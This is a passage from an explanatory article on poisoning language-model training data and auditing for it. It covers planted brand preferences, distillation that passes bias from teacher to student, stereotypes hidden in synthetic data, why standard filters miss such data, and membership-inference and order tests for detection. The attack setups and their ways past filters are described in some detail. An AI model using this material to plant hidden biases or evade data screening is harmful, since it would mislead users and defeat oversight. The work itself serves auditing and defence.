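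The pattern doesn't hold after fine-tuning. The same two models kept rises of 5.5 and 1.5 points at the lower count, and 7.4 and 2.7 points at the higher one. So even if a fixed number of texts can bias a base model of any size, you can't tell from that number how biased the chatbot will be.

A count of 250 documents is also not a sensible threshold for a brand preference. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, but 250 short comments about Citroen would total only about 12,500. That is half the smallest quantity in the Citroen experiment, which moved a base model by 3 points.

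How fast a model's belief changes seems to depend on the subject. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes experiments that continued the pre-training of existing models on text containing false facts. Answers tended to flip abruptly between one saved version of a model and the next. When all the added text was poisoned, answers shifted visibly after about 100,000 tokens. Answers about concrete, well-known facts changed more than answers about specialised ones. In one example, a model that had answered "puck" in every question format switched to "ball" in direct questions and true-or-false items, which is another reason to ask about a suspected bias in more than one way.

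### Planting a bias during fine-tuning

Poisoned examples can have much larger effects in fine-tuning than in pre-training. Fine-tuning uses far less text, and it comes at the end of training, so little or no clean training follows to weaken the examples' influence.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues planted content in one of three tasks: writing poems from a title, stories from a list of facts, or stories from a short summary of an event. They varied four things:

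- **Content:** a year, an animal, a location or a person's name.
- **Mode:** one fixed string, such as "Guatemala", or anything from a category, such as any country in Central America.
- **Mentions:** one or five in each poisoned example.
- **Length:** 100, 500 or 1,000 words.

A language model wrote the poisoned examples, and a second model rated how naturally the planted content fitted in. The first model could revise each example up to three times, and the researchers kept the most natural version that met the specification. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones from 20 unrelated tasks and fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on the mix.

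The attack success rate is the share of outputs on the target task that contain the planted content. On 500-word poems, it averaged 38.8% over all models and settings tested. In its most vulnerable setting, every model exceeded 70% except Mistral-7B, which reached 57.1%. The highest rate was 91.5%, for a model trained to mention years. Planting five mentions per example instead of one roughly doubled the success rate. In a separate comparison of lengths, the rate fell from 34% for 100-word texts to 12% for 1,000-word texts. Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability.

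On unrelated tasks, the planted content appeared in only 0.47% of outputs on average, so an auditor's chance of finding it depends heavily on the task they request. At these average rates, ten requests for a poem would produce the planted content at least once more than 99% of the time. An auditor making unrelated requests would need about 640 for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and a single mention of Guatemala in 640 answers wouldn't seem odd. Audits such as *Localize-and-Detect* therefore begin by looking for the affected task.

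### From a teacher model to its student

Many small models are trained by distillation, in which a developer collects a larger "teacher" model's answers to a set of prompts and trains a smaller "student" to imitate them. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested whether a planted bias passes from teacher to student. They invented a shopping brand, Gibble, and put 25 poisoned examples among the teacher's 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Each was a summary of a product review with a recommendation for Gibble added. One output summarized a customer's complaint that a glass had broken and cut their feet, and included a suggestion to find a sturdier one at Gibble Shopping.

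The poisoned teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither did so on other tasks, and clean versions never mentioned it. The rates varied widely over three runs (±9.8 points for the teacher and ±7.2 for the student), so this one comparison doesn't prove that students become more biased than their teachers. But the student also had the higher rate in the other three teacher-student pairings, two of which combined models from different developers.

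In a second version of the attack, 50 poisoned examples covered a range of tasks. On tasks that neither model had seen in fine-tuning, the teacher advertised Gibble 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%. This is likely because a much larger share of the student's training data was biased. Only 0.5% of the teacher's examples were poisoned, but the teacher then advertised Gibble in about 69% of its answers to the kinds of prompts used for distillation. At that rate, about 3,500 of the student's 5,000 examples would contain an advertisement, spread over ten tasks. The student could have learned to end every answer with one.

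The planted bias can also be a setting rather than a brand name. In another experiment, the teacher learned to set children's poems in the United States whatever the title. It did so in 76.0% of poems and its student in 89.0%, compared with less than 1% for clean models. Searching for a fixed string would not detect this bias, so another language model judged each poem.

As with rewritten web pages, a membership test for the original 25 examples should come back negative on the student, because it is not trained on them. The attacker in the experiment did have one advantage, knowing what kinds of tasks the student would learn from the teacher.

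### Why ordinary checks miss it

A developer might expect routine checks on fine-tuning data to catch the Gibble texts. Chaudhari and colleagues ran several on the planted answers and found nothing that would single them out:

| Check | What it looks for | Planted answers | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text that a language model finds surprising | 7.8 on average | 14.1 on average |
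| Toxicity classifier | Hateful or offensive language | 0% flagged | 0% flagged |
| Regard | Negative or positive attitudes, chiefly towards social groups | 32.9% negative, 19.0% positive | 61.4% negative, 3.1% positive |
| HONEST | Hurtful words from a hate lexicon | 0.008 | 0.006 |

High perplexity is meant to flag unusual text, but a language model had written the advertisements, and they were more predictable than the ordinary data. The toxicity and hate checks detect abuse, and the advertisements contained none. On the Regard measure, the poisoned answers looked more balanced than the clean ones, because clean answers on this task were mostly negative and the advertisements added a cheerful recommendation. Filtering out the most one-sided answers would have removed more clean answers than poisoned ones.

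Chaudhari and colleagues also asked a large language model to rate each example for bias from 1 to 10, without telling it what to look for. Its ratings of the planted examples looked the same as its ratings of clean examples from other tasks, partly because another model had already rewritten the planted examples to score low on a similar scale. The researchers suggest giving the rater specific rules for each task instead. For example, a rule that a summary of a review must not recommend other products would catch the Gibble recommendation, but only if someone thought to write that rule beforehand.

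Benchmark scores are no better for detecting the bias. On three standard tests, the poisoned *PoisonForge* models' scores differed from the originals' by 1.0 percentage point on average, and never by more than 3.4. A general-knowledge exam doesn't test poetry writing, so there's no reason to expect its scores to reflect changes in a model's poems.

Planted text can also be much less obvious than an advertisement. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model on reckless advice about extreme sports, which weakened its safety training. They then gave it a stereotype as a standing instruction, such as "Muslims are inherently violent and dangerous", and had it write stories and computer code. Filters removed every text that mentioned the group, even indirectly. The remaining texts were ordinary, including a romance between teenagers with magical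 powers and a function that converts text to capitals. They used these texts to fine-tune student models that had no such instruction.

They measured the result with BBQ, a benchmark of questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people committed a crime. The correct response is always "unknown". The bias score is

(stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / (both together) × (1 − accuracy) × 100

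so it's zero for a model that always says "unknown" or whose mistakes balance out. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on the stories, the score for questions about Muslims rose from 2.4 to 48.8. Stories written without the stereotype left it near its starting point. Averaged over four stereotypes, the score rose by 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo, although these averages use the worst point in training for each stereotype. At a single fixed point, the Llama figure was 21.6. The effect was much weaker when the teacher and the student came from different model families, and it didn't appear with mathematical solutions.

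Two safety classifiers checked about 30,000 of these training texts. They flagged several hundred, mostly for things like violence in horror stories, and none for the stereotype the texts contained.

Cho and colleagues also report that scores on three standard benchmarks barely moved, but this is harder to assess because the unit they give, percentage points, may be wrong. Their largest change is −0.12, for Llama on a science test. They also report changes as small as 0.03 on MBPP, a programming benchmark. Its standard test set has 500 problems, so one more wrong answer lowers the score by 0.2 points, and a single run on the full set couldn't produce a change of 0.03. If the numbers are really fractions, Llama lost 12 points on the science test, a drop large enough to raise questions in a routine benchmark check. The *PoisonForge* figures are better evidence that benchmarks miss this kind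 of bias.

### Screening a dataset with log-likelihoods

Cho and colleagues propose a way to find the hidden signal before anyone trains on the data. If a model wrote a text under a particular instruction, then the text should be slightly more probable when the same model sees that instruction again. For each prompt and response in the dataset, the auditor computes

w = log P(response | prompt, suspected instruction) − log P(response | prompt)

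and averages w over the dataset. One story tells the auditor almost nothing, but a tiny shift repeated over thousands of stories can add up to a clear signal.

The average means little by itself, because adding any sentence to the prompt changes the probabilities. So the auditor repeats the calculation with 20 harmless control sentences that have the same grammar. For the stereotype about Muslims, one control is "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable". The final score is the number of standard deviations by which the suspected instruction exceeds the controls:

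z = (average w for the suspected instruction − mean of the control averages) / standard deviation of the control averages

A dataset with z above 3 counts as contaminated. Because this criterion applies to datasets, the results don't directly measure whether a model trained on one became biased.

The method flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets (a recall of 62.5%) and none of the 12 neutral ones. Twelve neutral datasets are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since the true rate could still be as high as 26%. If one dataset in ten were biased, precision could be anywhere from 21% to 100%.

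Cho and colleagues say that stronger biases are easier to detect, but the results only partly support this. The method caught the bias about religion, which had the largest effect on the students, in all six datasets. It caught the stereotype that men are better leaders in only one of six, even though that stereotype raised students' bias scores by 13.5 points on average, more than the stereotypes about race or poverty did. One of the datasets it missed had raised OLMo's score by 22.3 points.

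The more serious problem is choosing a model to do the scoring. All of these results come from matched judging, in which Llama scores text that Llama wrote, Mistral scores Mistral's, and so on. When one model judged another's text, scores rose for every suspected instruction, and neutral datasets reached a z of up to 6.15, twice the threshold. The researchers attribute these false positives to a mismatch between the text and what the judge would have written. Raising the threshold is a poor remedy because only 6 of the 24 biased datasets scored above 6.15, even with matched judging. Auditors can't always use a matched judge either, because they often can't tell which model wrote a dataset of unknown origin.

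The auditor also has to guess which bias to test for. Under matched judging, a threshold of 3 should give a false alarm rate of roughly 0.5% per guess, so trying 200 different stereotypes on a clean dataset would produce about one false alarm. And the method needs the dataset, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

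## Testing whether a single text was in the training data

Someone who has a model but not its training data can still test whether a suspicious text was in that data by measuring the probability the model assigns to the text. Training raises the probability of the texts a model learns from, so an unusually high probability may be a sign that the text was among them. Judging what counts as unusual is hard, because a model also assigns a high probability to any plain, predictable sentence.

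### Six scores for one sentence

Suppose a forum comment answers a question about unpaved roads with "We recommend Citroen for gravel". An auditor has a suspect fine-tuned model and its base model, and wants to know whether the comment was in the fine-tuning data. The log probabilities below are fictional, and each word counts as one token. The logarithms are natural, so −0.4 means a probability of 67% and −3.5 means 3%.

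| | We | recommend | Citroen | for | gravel | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | −0.4 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −1.4 |
| Base model | −0.5 | −0.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 | −5.2 | −2.2 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Every word is more probable in the suspect model, but "Citroen" and "gravel" account for 3.7 of the total difference of 4.0.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) surveys most of the scores that researchers calculate from token probabilities. In the formulas, ℓt is the log probability of token t given the tokens before it, and T is the number of tokens.

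| Score | Formula | Suspect model | Base model | Members tend to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −(ℓ1 + … + ℓT) / T | 1.4 | 2.2 | Low |
| Zlib | average loss / compressed length in bytes | 0.036 | 0.056 | Low |
| Min-K%, with k = 40 | mean of the lowest 40% of the ℓt | −2.75 | −4.6 | High |
| Min-K%++ | mean of the lowest k% of (ℓt − μt)/σt | Needs the whole vocabulary | Needs the whole vocabulary | High |
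| Perturbed neighbours | mean ℓt of the text − average of the same mean over edited versions | Needs edited versions | Needs edited versions | High |
| Likelihood ratio | log P(text) in the suspect model − log P(text) in a reference model | 4.0 | Used as the reference | High |

Average loss is the simplest score. Some studies instead report perplexity (4.1 and 9.0 here), which is e raised to the average loss and so ranks texts in the same order. A predictable sentence gets a low value on both, so it looks like a member even if it was not in the training data.

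The zlib score is meant to correct for this using an ordinary file compressor. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) gives the formula as the loss divided by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so it needs a lower loss to get the same score. The score is of little use on one short sentence because zlib's fixed overhead outweighs any saving, turning these 31 characters into 39 bytes. If the formula uses an average loss, long texts also get lower scores than short ones whether or not they are members, so the auditor should only compare texts of similar length.

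Min-K% averages the log probabilities of only the least probable k% of tokens in a text. It is based on the idea that a text outside the training data usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while training on a text raises the probability of such words. For a five-token text with k at 40, the score is the average of the two lowest log probabilities.

Min-K%++ also accounts for how many words were plausible at each position. It subtracts μt from the word's log probability and divides the result by σt, where μt is the average log probability over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and σt is the standard deviation. Suppose that many words could follow "for", so that μt is −4.0 and σt is 1.0. "Gravel", at −3.5, then scores +0.5, which is better than a typical candidate. If only a few words were likely where "Citroen" appears,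 with μt at −1.0 and σt at 1.0, then "Citroen", at −2.0, scores −1.0. "Citroen" now looks less like training data than "gravel", even though its log probability is higher.

In the perturbed-neighbours test, the auditor makes slightly edited versions of the text, such as "We suggest Citroen for gravel", and measures how much less probable they are than the original under the model. If the original had an average log-probability of −1.4 per token and three edited versions had averages of −1.7, −1.9 and −2.1, the mean for the edited versions would be −1.9 and the score would be −1.4 − (−1.9) = 0.5.

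A gap of that size may come from wording rather than membership. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested 92 sentences from public-domain novels against copies with one word replaced by a synonym, using models whose training data is public. An index of that data gave the exact number of times each sentence appeared. In over 90% of pairs the original was more probable, by about 0.4 per token. But the gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times, so it mostly reflects the novelist's choice of words, which is more natural than a swapped-in synonym and therefore more probable under the model.

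The likelihood ratio accounts for predictability most directly, because a sentence that is easy to predict will be easy for both models. The difference of 4.0 means that the suspect model gives the whole sentence about 55 times the probability that the base model does. A good reference model resembles the suspect model in everything except training on the text. For fine-tuning data, the base model comes close to meeting this standard. For pre-training data, the auditor might have to use another developer's model, whose training data may include the same forum.

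### Why a sentence nobody trained on can rise too

A rise of 0.8 per token has to be compared with the change in other sentences before it counts as good evidence. Graf and colleagues showed with their swapped-name test that training on praise of Citroen also makes new praise of Citroen more probable. A paraphrase of the suspect comment may therefore become more probable without having been in the data, and so may unrelated talk about cars if the developer fine-tuned the model on forum conversations.

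An auditor can separate these effects by scoring a paraphrase and mirrored versions in which the rival takes Citroen's place. The figures in this table are also fictional.

| Sentence | Base model, mean | Suspect model, mean | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| We recommend Citroen for gravel | −2.2 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| We recommend Renault for gravel | −2.3 | −2.0 | 0.3 |
| On gravel, buy a Citroen | −2.6 | −2.1 | 0.5 |
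| On gravel, buy a Renault | −2.7 | −2.5 | 0.2 |

The Renault sentence rose by 0.3, so that much of the suspect model's increase comes from this kind of writing, whichever brand it praises. Subtracting it leaves 0.5 for the Citroen version. The paraphrase also rose by 0.3 more than its own mirror, which suggests that the model has moved towards the claim as well as the wording. Only the remaining 0.2 is specific to the suspect sentence, and even that might just mean that the training texts sounded more like the suspect sentence than like the paraphrase.

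The mirror works best for opinions. If the suspect sentence is a true fact about Citroen, its mirror is false, and any accurate article about the company could raise the score of the suspect sentence but not of its mirror. Brand names can also split into different numbers of tokens, which is another reason to compare the rises in score and not just the suspect model's scores.

The probability a model assigns to a real text can rise even when the text isn't in the training data, sometimes by more than the effect of including it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. The institute's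 original run served as the control, since it used the same data in the same order except for the substitutions.

For arXiv papers inserted once into the training data, the log probability per token rose by 0.0232 more than for their matched partners. But it also rose by 0.0421 for arXiv papers that were never inserted. Someone who saw a rise of 0.04 in a suspect paper, with no matched paper for comparison, could easily conclude wrongly that the paper was in the training data. The effect of one exposure is also much smaller than the 0.8 in the fictional example, which is closer to what heavy fine-tuning might produce.

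### How well the scores work on pre-training data

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for measuring these scores with as few other differences between members and non-members as possible. It uses the OLMo 2 family because the training data is public at every stage, so researchers can check membership instead of guessing it from dates.

The benchmark covers nine kinds of text, including web pages, academic papers, computer code and chatbot conversations. The researchers took non-members from the same sources as the training data. They rejected any candidate in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences also appeared in that data, which left an average overlap of 5.3%. A search algorithm then chose members with nearly the same word frequencies as the non-members, and similar dates where these were available. For sources that the developers had filtered by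 quality, the researchers used texts that had only just passed or only just failed the filter. Each kind of text had between 113 and 1,040 members and the same number of non-members, with almost the same total length.

Eighteen methods were tested on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fifteen were unsupervised, meaning they needed no examples labelled as in or out of the training data. The AUCs below are for some of these methods, applied to single texts.

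| Method | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Zlib | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Perturbed neighbours | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| All unsupervised methods | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, had the best average at 0.68. The best of the three supervised methods matched it when trained and tested on the same kind of text, but fell to 0.61 on kinds it hadn't trained on. Min-K%++, which was meant to improve on Min-K%, did worse than it.

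Detection gets easier as models grow, but the gains level off. Among the unsupervised methods with an average AUC of at least 0.60, the mean rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, and then by only 0.01 at 32 billion. The best supervised method declined slightly between 13 and 32 billion. We can't tell from these results what would happen in a far larger commercial model, but they give little reason to expect that size will solve the problem.

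The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of text. The stronger methods reached an AUC of about 0.9 on two sets of purpose-written school maths problems, but averaged 0.59 on everything outside the three curated maths sets. Their AUC on ordinary web pages was 0.62, which is probably the better guide to how well they would detect planted comments about cars. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, since each web page had appeared nine times on average, more often than the more detectable maths texts.

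An auditor can't simply trust or reverse a score, as the unsupervised method ReCaLL shows. ReCaLL measures how much the probability of a text changes when a known non-member comes before it. On the two school maths sets, its AUC was about 0.1. The researchers explain that the problems all share a rigid format, so the preceding problem served as a worked example and made members more probable instead of less. Reversing the score would help with maths, but it would gain nothing before mid-training, where the average AUC was close to 0.5.

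Banaei and colleagues tested a likelihood ratio to a reference model, which Shi and colleagues did not include. With the best possible reference, the same model trained without the inserted documents, the ratio had an AUC of 0.767, while scores that used no reference stayed within 0.07 of chance. Nobody outside the experiment would have that reference, but using another official run, trained on the data in a different order, retained 92% of the AUC advantage over chance. A very good substitute can therefore work if the developer publishes enough for someone to make one.

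Even with an AUC of 0.767, an auditor can't say much about any particular document. With one threshold for all kinds of text and a false positive rate of 1%, the ratio detected only 3.8% of the members. Suppose an auditor tests comments of which 4% are members, roughly the earlier estimate for comments planted on pages that a crawler has already copied. Only about 14% of the flagged comments would be members. A version that standardised each token and used a separate threshold for each kind of text detected 31.4% of the members, which would raise that share to 57%. To set such thresholds, however, the auditor needs many known non-members of exactly the same kind as the text being tested.

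More copies help, though how many depends on the text and the test. Banaei and colleagues could identify most of the inserted arXiv papers at a 1% false positive rate once each had appeared between four and eight times. Nik Khah tested sentences of 10 to 16 words with average loss alone, and found no improvement at all up to 999 copies:

| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.66 |
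| 10–99 | 0.59 |
| 100–999 | 0.57 |
| About 1,200 (median for famous lines) | 0.83 |

A full paper gives the test thousands of tokens, and Banaei and colleagues compared two nearly identical models. A planted comment of 37 words is much more like one of the sentences. Nik Khah also points out that lines with over a thousand copies are famous, so the 0.83 could partly measure how well known they are. An auditor who has a whole campaign's comments has a better chance if they combine the evidence from many texts.

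### Classifiers that never see the model

A membership test can get a high AUC without detecting membership. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference in topic, date or style between the members and non-members in the test set. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members. Anybody could sort many of those pages correctly from recent dates and names alone.

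A blind baseline measures how well members (texts that were in the training data) can be told apart from non-members without querying the model. It is a classifier that uses only the texts, so any success it has must come from differences between the two sets. A simple version counts how often each word appears in each text, trains on some of the labelled texts and classifies the rest.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) ran classifiers that had no access to the model on published test sets, and found that the classifiers could reliably tell members from non-members. On several of those sets, the classifiers beat the best reported membership tests, which did have access to the model. The researchers conclude that evaluations on these sets can't be trusted and that the tests may not be detecting membership at all. The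 tests could still work, but a score that a blind classifier can match isn't evidence that they do.

A word-counting classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text in OLMo-Detect, which suggests that the members and non-members have similar vocabulary. However, a classifier that ignores word order could miss differences in sentence structure or layout. The researchers also made a shifted version of the benchmark for seven of the nine kinds of text, keeping the same non-members but replacing the carefully matched members with random ones.

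The AUC of every unsupervised method tested on the shifted version changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of text, by as much as 0.42. The direction of the change was also unpredictable. On web pages about mathematics, the shift raised the AUC for perplexity by 0.29 and lowered it for zlib by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't assume that a poorly matched test overstates a method's performance, or correct the result by subtracting a fixed amount.

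Even small choices about non-members can affect the AUC. Nik Khah tested the same twelve famous lines against edited versions of famous lines, then against newly composed sentences in a different register, and the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94. The members, the model and the score were the same in both tests, but with so few sentences the size of the change is very uncertain.

The auditor should compare the suspicious Citroen posts from a 2025 forum thread with posts of similar length from the same forum and month, rather than with articles from a motoring magazine. The auditor needs some reason to think the comparison posts weren't in the training data, and should run a blind classifier on the two sets before running anything on the model.

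### Fine-tuned models are easier to test

Membership tests work much better on fine-tuning data because fine-tuning sets are small, developers often train on them several times, and the base model is often available as a reference.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, developed a score called EZ-MIA that looks only at the fine-tuned model's errors, the positions where its top prediction isn't the word that actually comes next. Both models usually do well on the easy words, so those words reveal little. At the errors, fine-tuning on a text tends to raise the probability of the right word even if another word still comes first. The score is

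EZ = total rise in log probability at the errors / total fall in log probability at the errors

In the suspect sentence, the errors are probably "Citroen" and "gravel". Their log probabilities rose by 2.0 and 1.7, a total of 3.7. Because neither fell, the formula would divide by zero. A longer comment with one more error, whose log probability fell by 0.5, would score 3.7/0.5 = 7.4. The researchers used passages of 128 tokens, which provide more errors for calculating the ratio. EZ-MIA needs one pass through each model, compared with about 101 for perturbed neighbours.

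The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 10,000 passages three times and tested it on those passages and 10,000 others. On Wikipedia text, the AUC was 0.984, and the test identified 66.3% of the fine-tuning passages at a 1% false positive rate and 14.0% at a 0.1% rate. On news articles, the AUC was 0.993, and the test identified 82.6% of the fine-tuning passages at a 1% false positive rate.

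How well the test works depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. Many people use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, because it needs far fewer computing resources. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same news articles with LoRA, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 82.6% to 1.5%. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, it fell from 99.0% to 17.6%. An auditor who doesn't know how a developer fine-tuned a model therefore can't tell whether a negative result is evidence that the text wasn't in the training data.

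Three of the same researchers and a colleague then replaced the formula with a classifier in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned ten models on three collections of text themselves, so they knew which passages were members and could use them to train the classifier. For each token, the classifier receives 154 numbers describing the predictions of the fine-tuned and base models. They call the method Learned Transfer MIA because the same classifier works on models it wasn't trained on.

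This table gives averages for seven models that weren't among the ten. All seven are transformers, the standard design for language models, and each was fine-tuned on four datasets. The figures are again for single texts.

| Method | AUC | Recall at 1% false positive rate | Recall at 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.622 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Likelihood ratio to the base model | 0.760 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
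| EZ-MIA | 0.887 | 23.0% | 6.1% |
| Learned Transfer MIA | 0.908 | 37.5% | 17.1% |

If one in ten of the comments that an auditor tested were members, meaning they were in the training data, the learned classifier would have a precision of 81% at a 1% false positive rate, and the likelihood ratio would have a precision of 38%. EZ-MIA and the classifier differ in AUC by only 0.021, but the classifier finds nearly three times as many members at the strictest setting. On Wikipedia text, EZ-MIA found almost none of the members for several of the models at a 1% false positive rate.

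Although the classifier had trained only on transformers, it also reached AUCs of 0.936 to 0.972 on three non-transformer models. In every case, its most useful inputs compared the fine-tuned model with its base. Variety in the training examples helped more than quantity. Training on 600 passages from each of 30 combinations of model and dataset gave an AUC of 0.860, while training on 18,000 passages from a single combination gave 0.796.

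The researchers call the access they need black-box because they never look at the weights. But the classifier uses the scores that both models give to every word in the vocabulary, which a chat window doesn't show, so in practice the method suits an auditor who has downloaded both models.

### With nothing but the model's answers

Most people who suspect a commercial chatbot can only ask it questions. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared four tests that need nothing more:

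- Name cloze: hide a name in the passage and ask the model to fill it in.
- DE-COP: show the real passage among three paraphrases and ask which one comes from the named source.
- Prefix probing: give the start of the passage and see whether the model continues it word for word.
- Familiarity ranking: ask the model to rank the real passage, a paraphrase and an unrelated passage by how likely each is to appear in the source.

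They ran these on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with extracts from arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles. The AUCs ranged from 0.419 to 0.568. The highest is about two standard errors above chance, which is unsurprising for the highest of 46 results.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DE-COP had an AUC of 0.548, barely better than guessing. The model picked the real passage in 91.8% of cases for arXiv papers that were probably in its training data, but also in 82.3% of cases for papers published after its training data ends. A capable model can often recognise the original by its style or work out which version fits the title. Prefix probing, by contrast, found almost nothing at the researchers' chosen threshold of 20 matching tokens.

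The study used dates to decide which texts to count as training data, so some of those texts may never have been in it, which would push the AUC towards 0.5. The Wikipedia test compared old and new versions of the same articles, and a new version may still contain old sentences. The newest models tested came out in July 2024, and later ones might behave differently, although the stronger models in the study had more false positives as well as more true positives.

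These tests also lose information by reducing each passage to a yes or no. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) proposes a finer measure that counts partial matches. It gives the model the start of a text, samples several continuations, and scores how much each overlaps with the real one. Even so, a model that has learned a preference for Citroen may never repeat a forum comment closely enough for a comparison of wording to show that the comment was in its training data.

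### Whether a paraphrase counts as a member

So far, a text has counted as a member only if that exact text was in the training data. This definition is often too strict. A search of Nik Khah's index misses a sentence if the indexed copy has a different kind of quotation mark. He also wrote twelve edits of famous lines, and other people had already published two of them. An auditor who writes an "untrained" paraphrase therefore can't be certain that nobody has posted it before.

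Some researchers therefore count near matches as members too. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, give the example of "Harry Potter drew his wand" and "The wand was drawn by Harry Potter". They define membership using a distance d between texts and a radius r:

x is a member if the training data contains some text x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r

With a radius of zero, only exact matches count. The distance could be the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, the share of short word sequences the two texts don't have in common, or the distance between vectors that represent their meaning.

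The choice of distance measure matters a great deal when testing for a suspected bias. If the suspect comment is "We recommend Citroen for gravel", then "We recommend Renault for gravel" differs from it by one word, while "On gravel, buy a Citroen" shares two words with it. Counting edits could therefore match the opposite recommendation and miss the paraphrase. Comparing vectors should work better for the paraphrase, but it may also place the opposite recommendation close to the comment because both are about the same topic. The auditor would have to define a match by the claim, for example as any text that recommends Citroen over its rivals on rough roads.

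This wider definition suits the case of a developer who rewrites web pages before training, since a claim can survive rewording. But it also makes a positive result much less informative. Many Citroen owners have probably praised the suspension online without being paid, so nearly every large model would count as having trained on the claim. The scores also depend mainly on exact wording, as Shi and colleagues point out, so they are poorly suited to finding members by meaning. Mangaokar and colleagues found that poisoned training data can push the existing tests well below chance, even under the wider definition.

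## Testing whether a whole source was in the training data

People who plant praise of Citroen usually plant several comments, so an auditor often has a batch of suspicious texts to test. A score that gives only weak evidence that each comment was in the training data can give strong evidence about the batch, if the auditor has a fair baseline to compare it with.

### What averaging does to a weak signal

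The numbers in this part are arithmetic, not measurements. Assume again that scores follow normal curves, and that texts in the training data score 0.66 standard deviations higher on average than other texts, which gives an AUC of 0.68. When the auditor averages the scores of n independent texts, the gap between members and non-members stays the same, but random variation shrinks by a factor of √n. In units of the new, smaller standard deviation:

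separation of the averages = 0.66 × √n

For fifty comments, the separation is 4.7 and the AUC is 0.9995. A detector that is nearly useless on one comment could therefore distinguish almost perfectly between a model trained on all fifty and one trained on none.

Averaging magnifies a false signal in the same way. Suppose the model never trained on the suspicious comments, but they score 0.3 standard deviations higher than the comparison texts because their language is plainer. On single comments this gives an AUC of 0.58, which an auditor might not notice. On batches of fifty, the separation grows to 2.1 standard deviations and the AUC to 0.93. A threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms would wrongly flag 68% of these batches, and adding more comments to each batch would raise that rate.

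The √n factor also requires the texts to be independent. If one script wrote all the comments from a template, their scores will tend to be high or low together. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two comments, fifty of them give a separation of 1.9 instead of 4.7, and no number of comments could raise it above 2.1.

### The order test

One way to avoid a style difference is to compare a dataset with itself. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, did this for benchmarks, which are usually files of questions in no meaningful order. A model may learn which question follows which by training on the file, but without that training it should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other, except by chance.

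The test has five steps:

1. Cut the file into groups of neighbouring questions, for example 50 groups of 20.
2. Calculate the log probability of each group in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each group many times, and average the log probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the shuffled average from the published-order value.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference over all the groups is above zero.

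The result is a p-value, the probability that a model with no exposure to the file would produce a difference at least this large. An auditor who flags only files with p-values below 1% will wrongly flag about 1% of clean files. The auditor doesn't need any text known to be absent from the training data to set this threshold. Topic, date and style can't cause a false alarm, because both sides of the comparison contain the same questions.

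To check the test, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten benchmark files, most with about 1,000 questions. They shuffled each file beforehand so that its order was random. The test missed all three files that they included once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven files that they included 10 or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In a second experiment, with one to seven copies, the test detected some files at two copies and became reliable at around four.

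They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign that the models had trained on the files. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. The researchers advise caution about this result because they ran many tests, and one could give a low p-value by chance.

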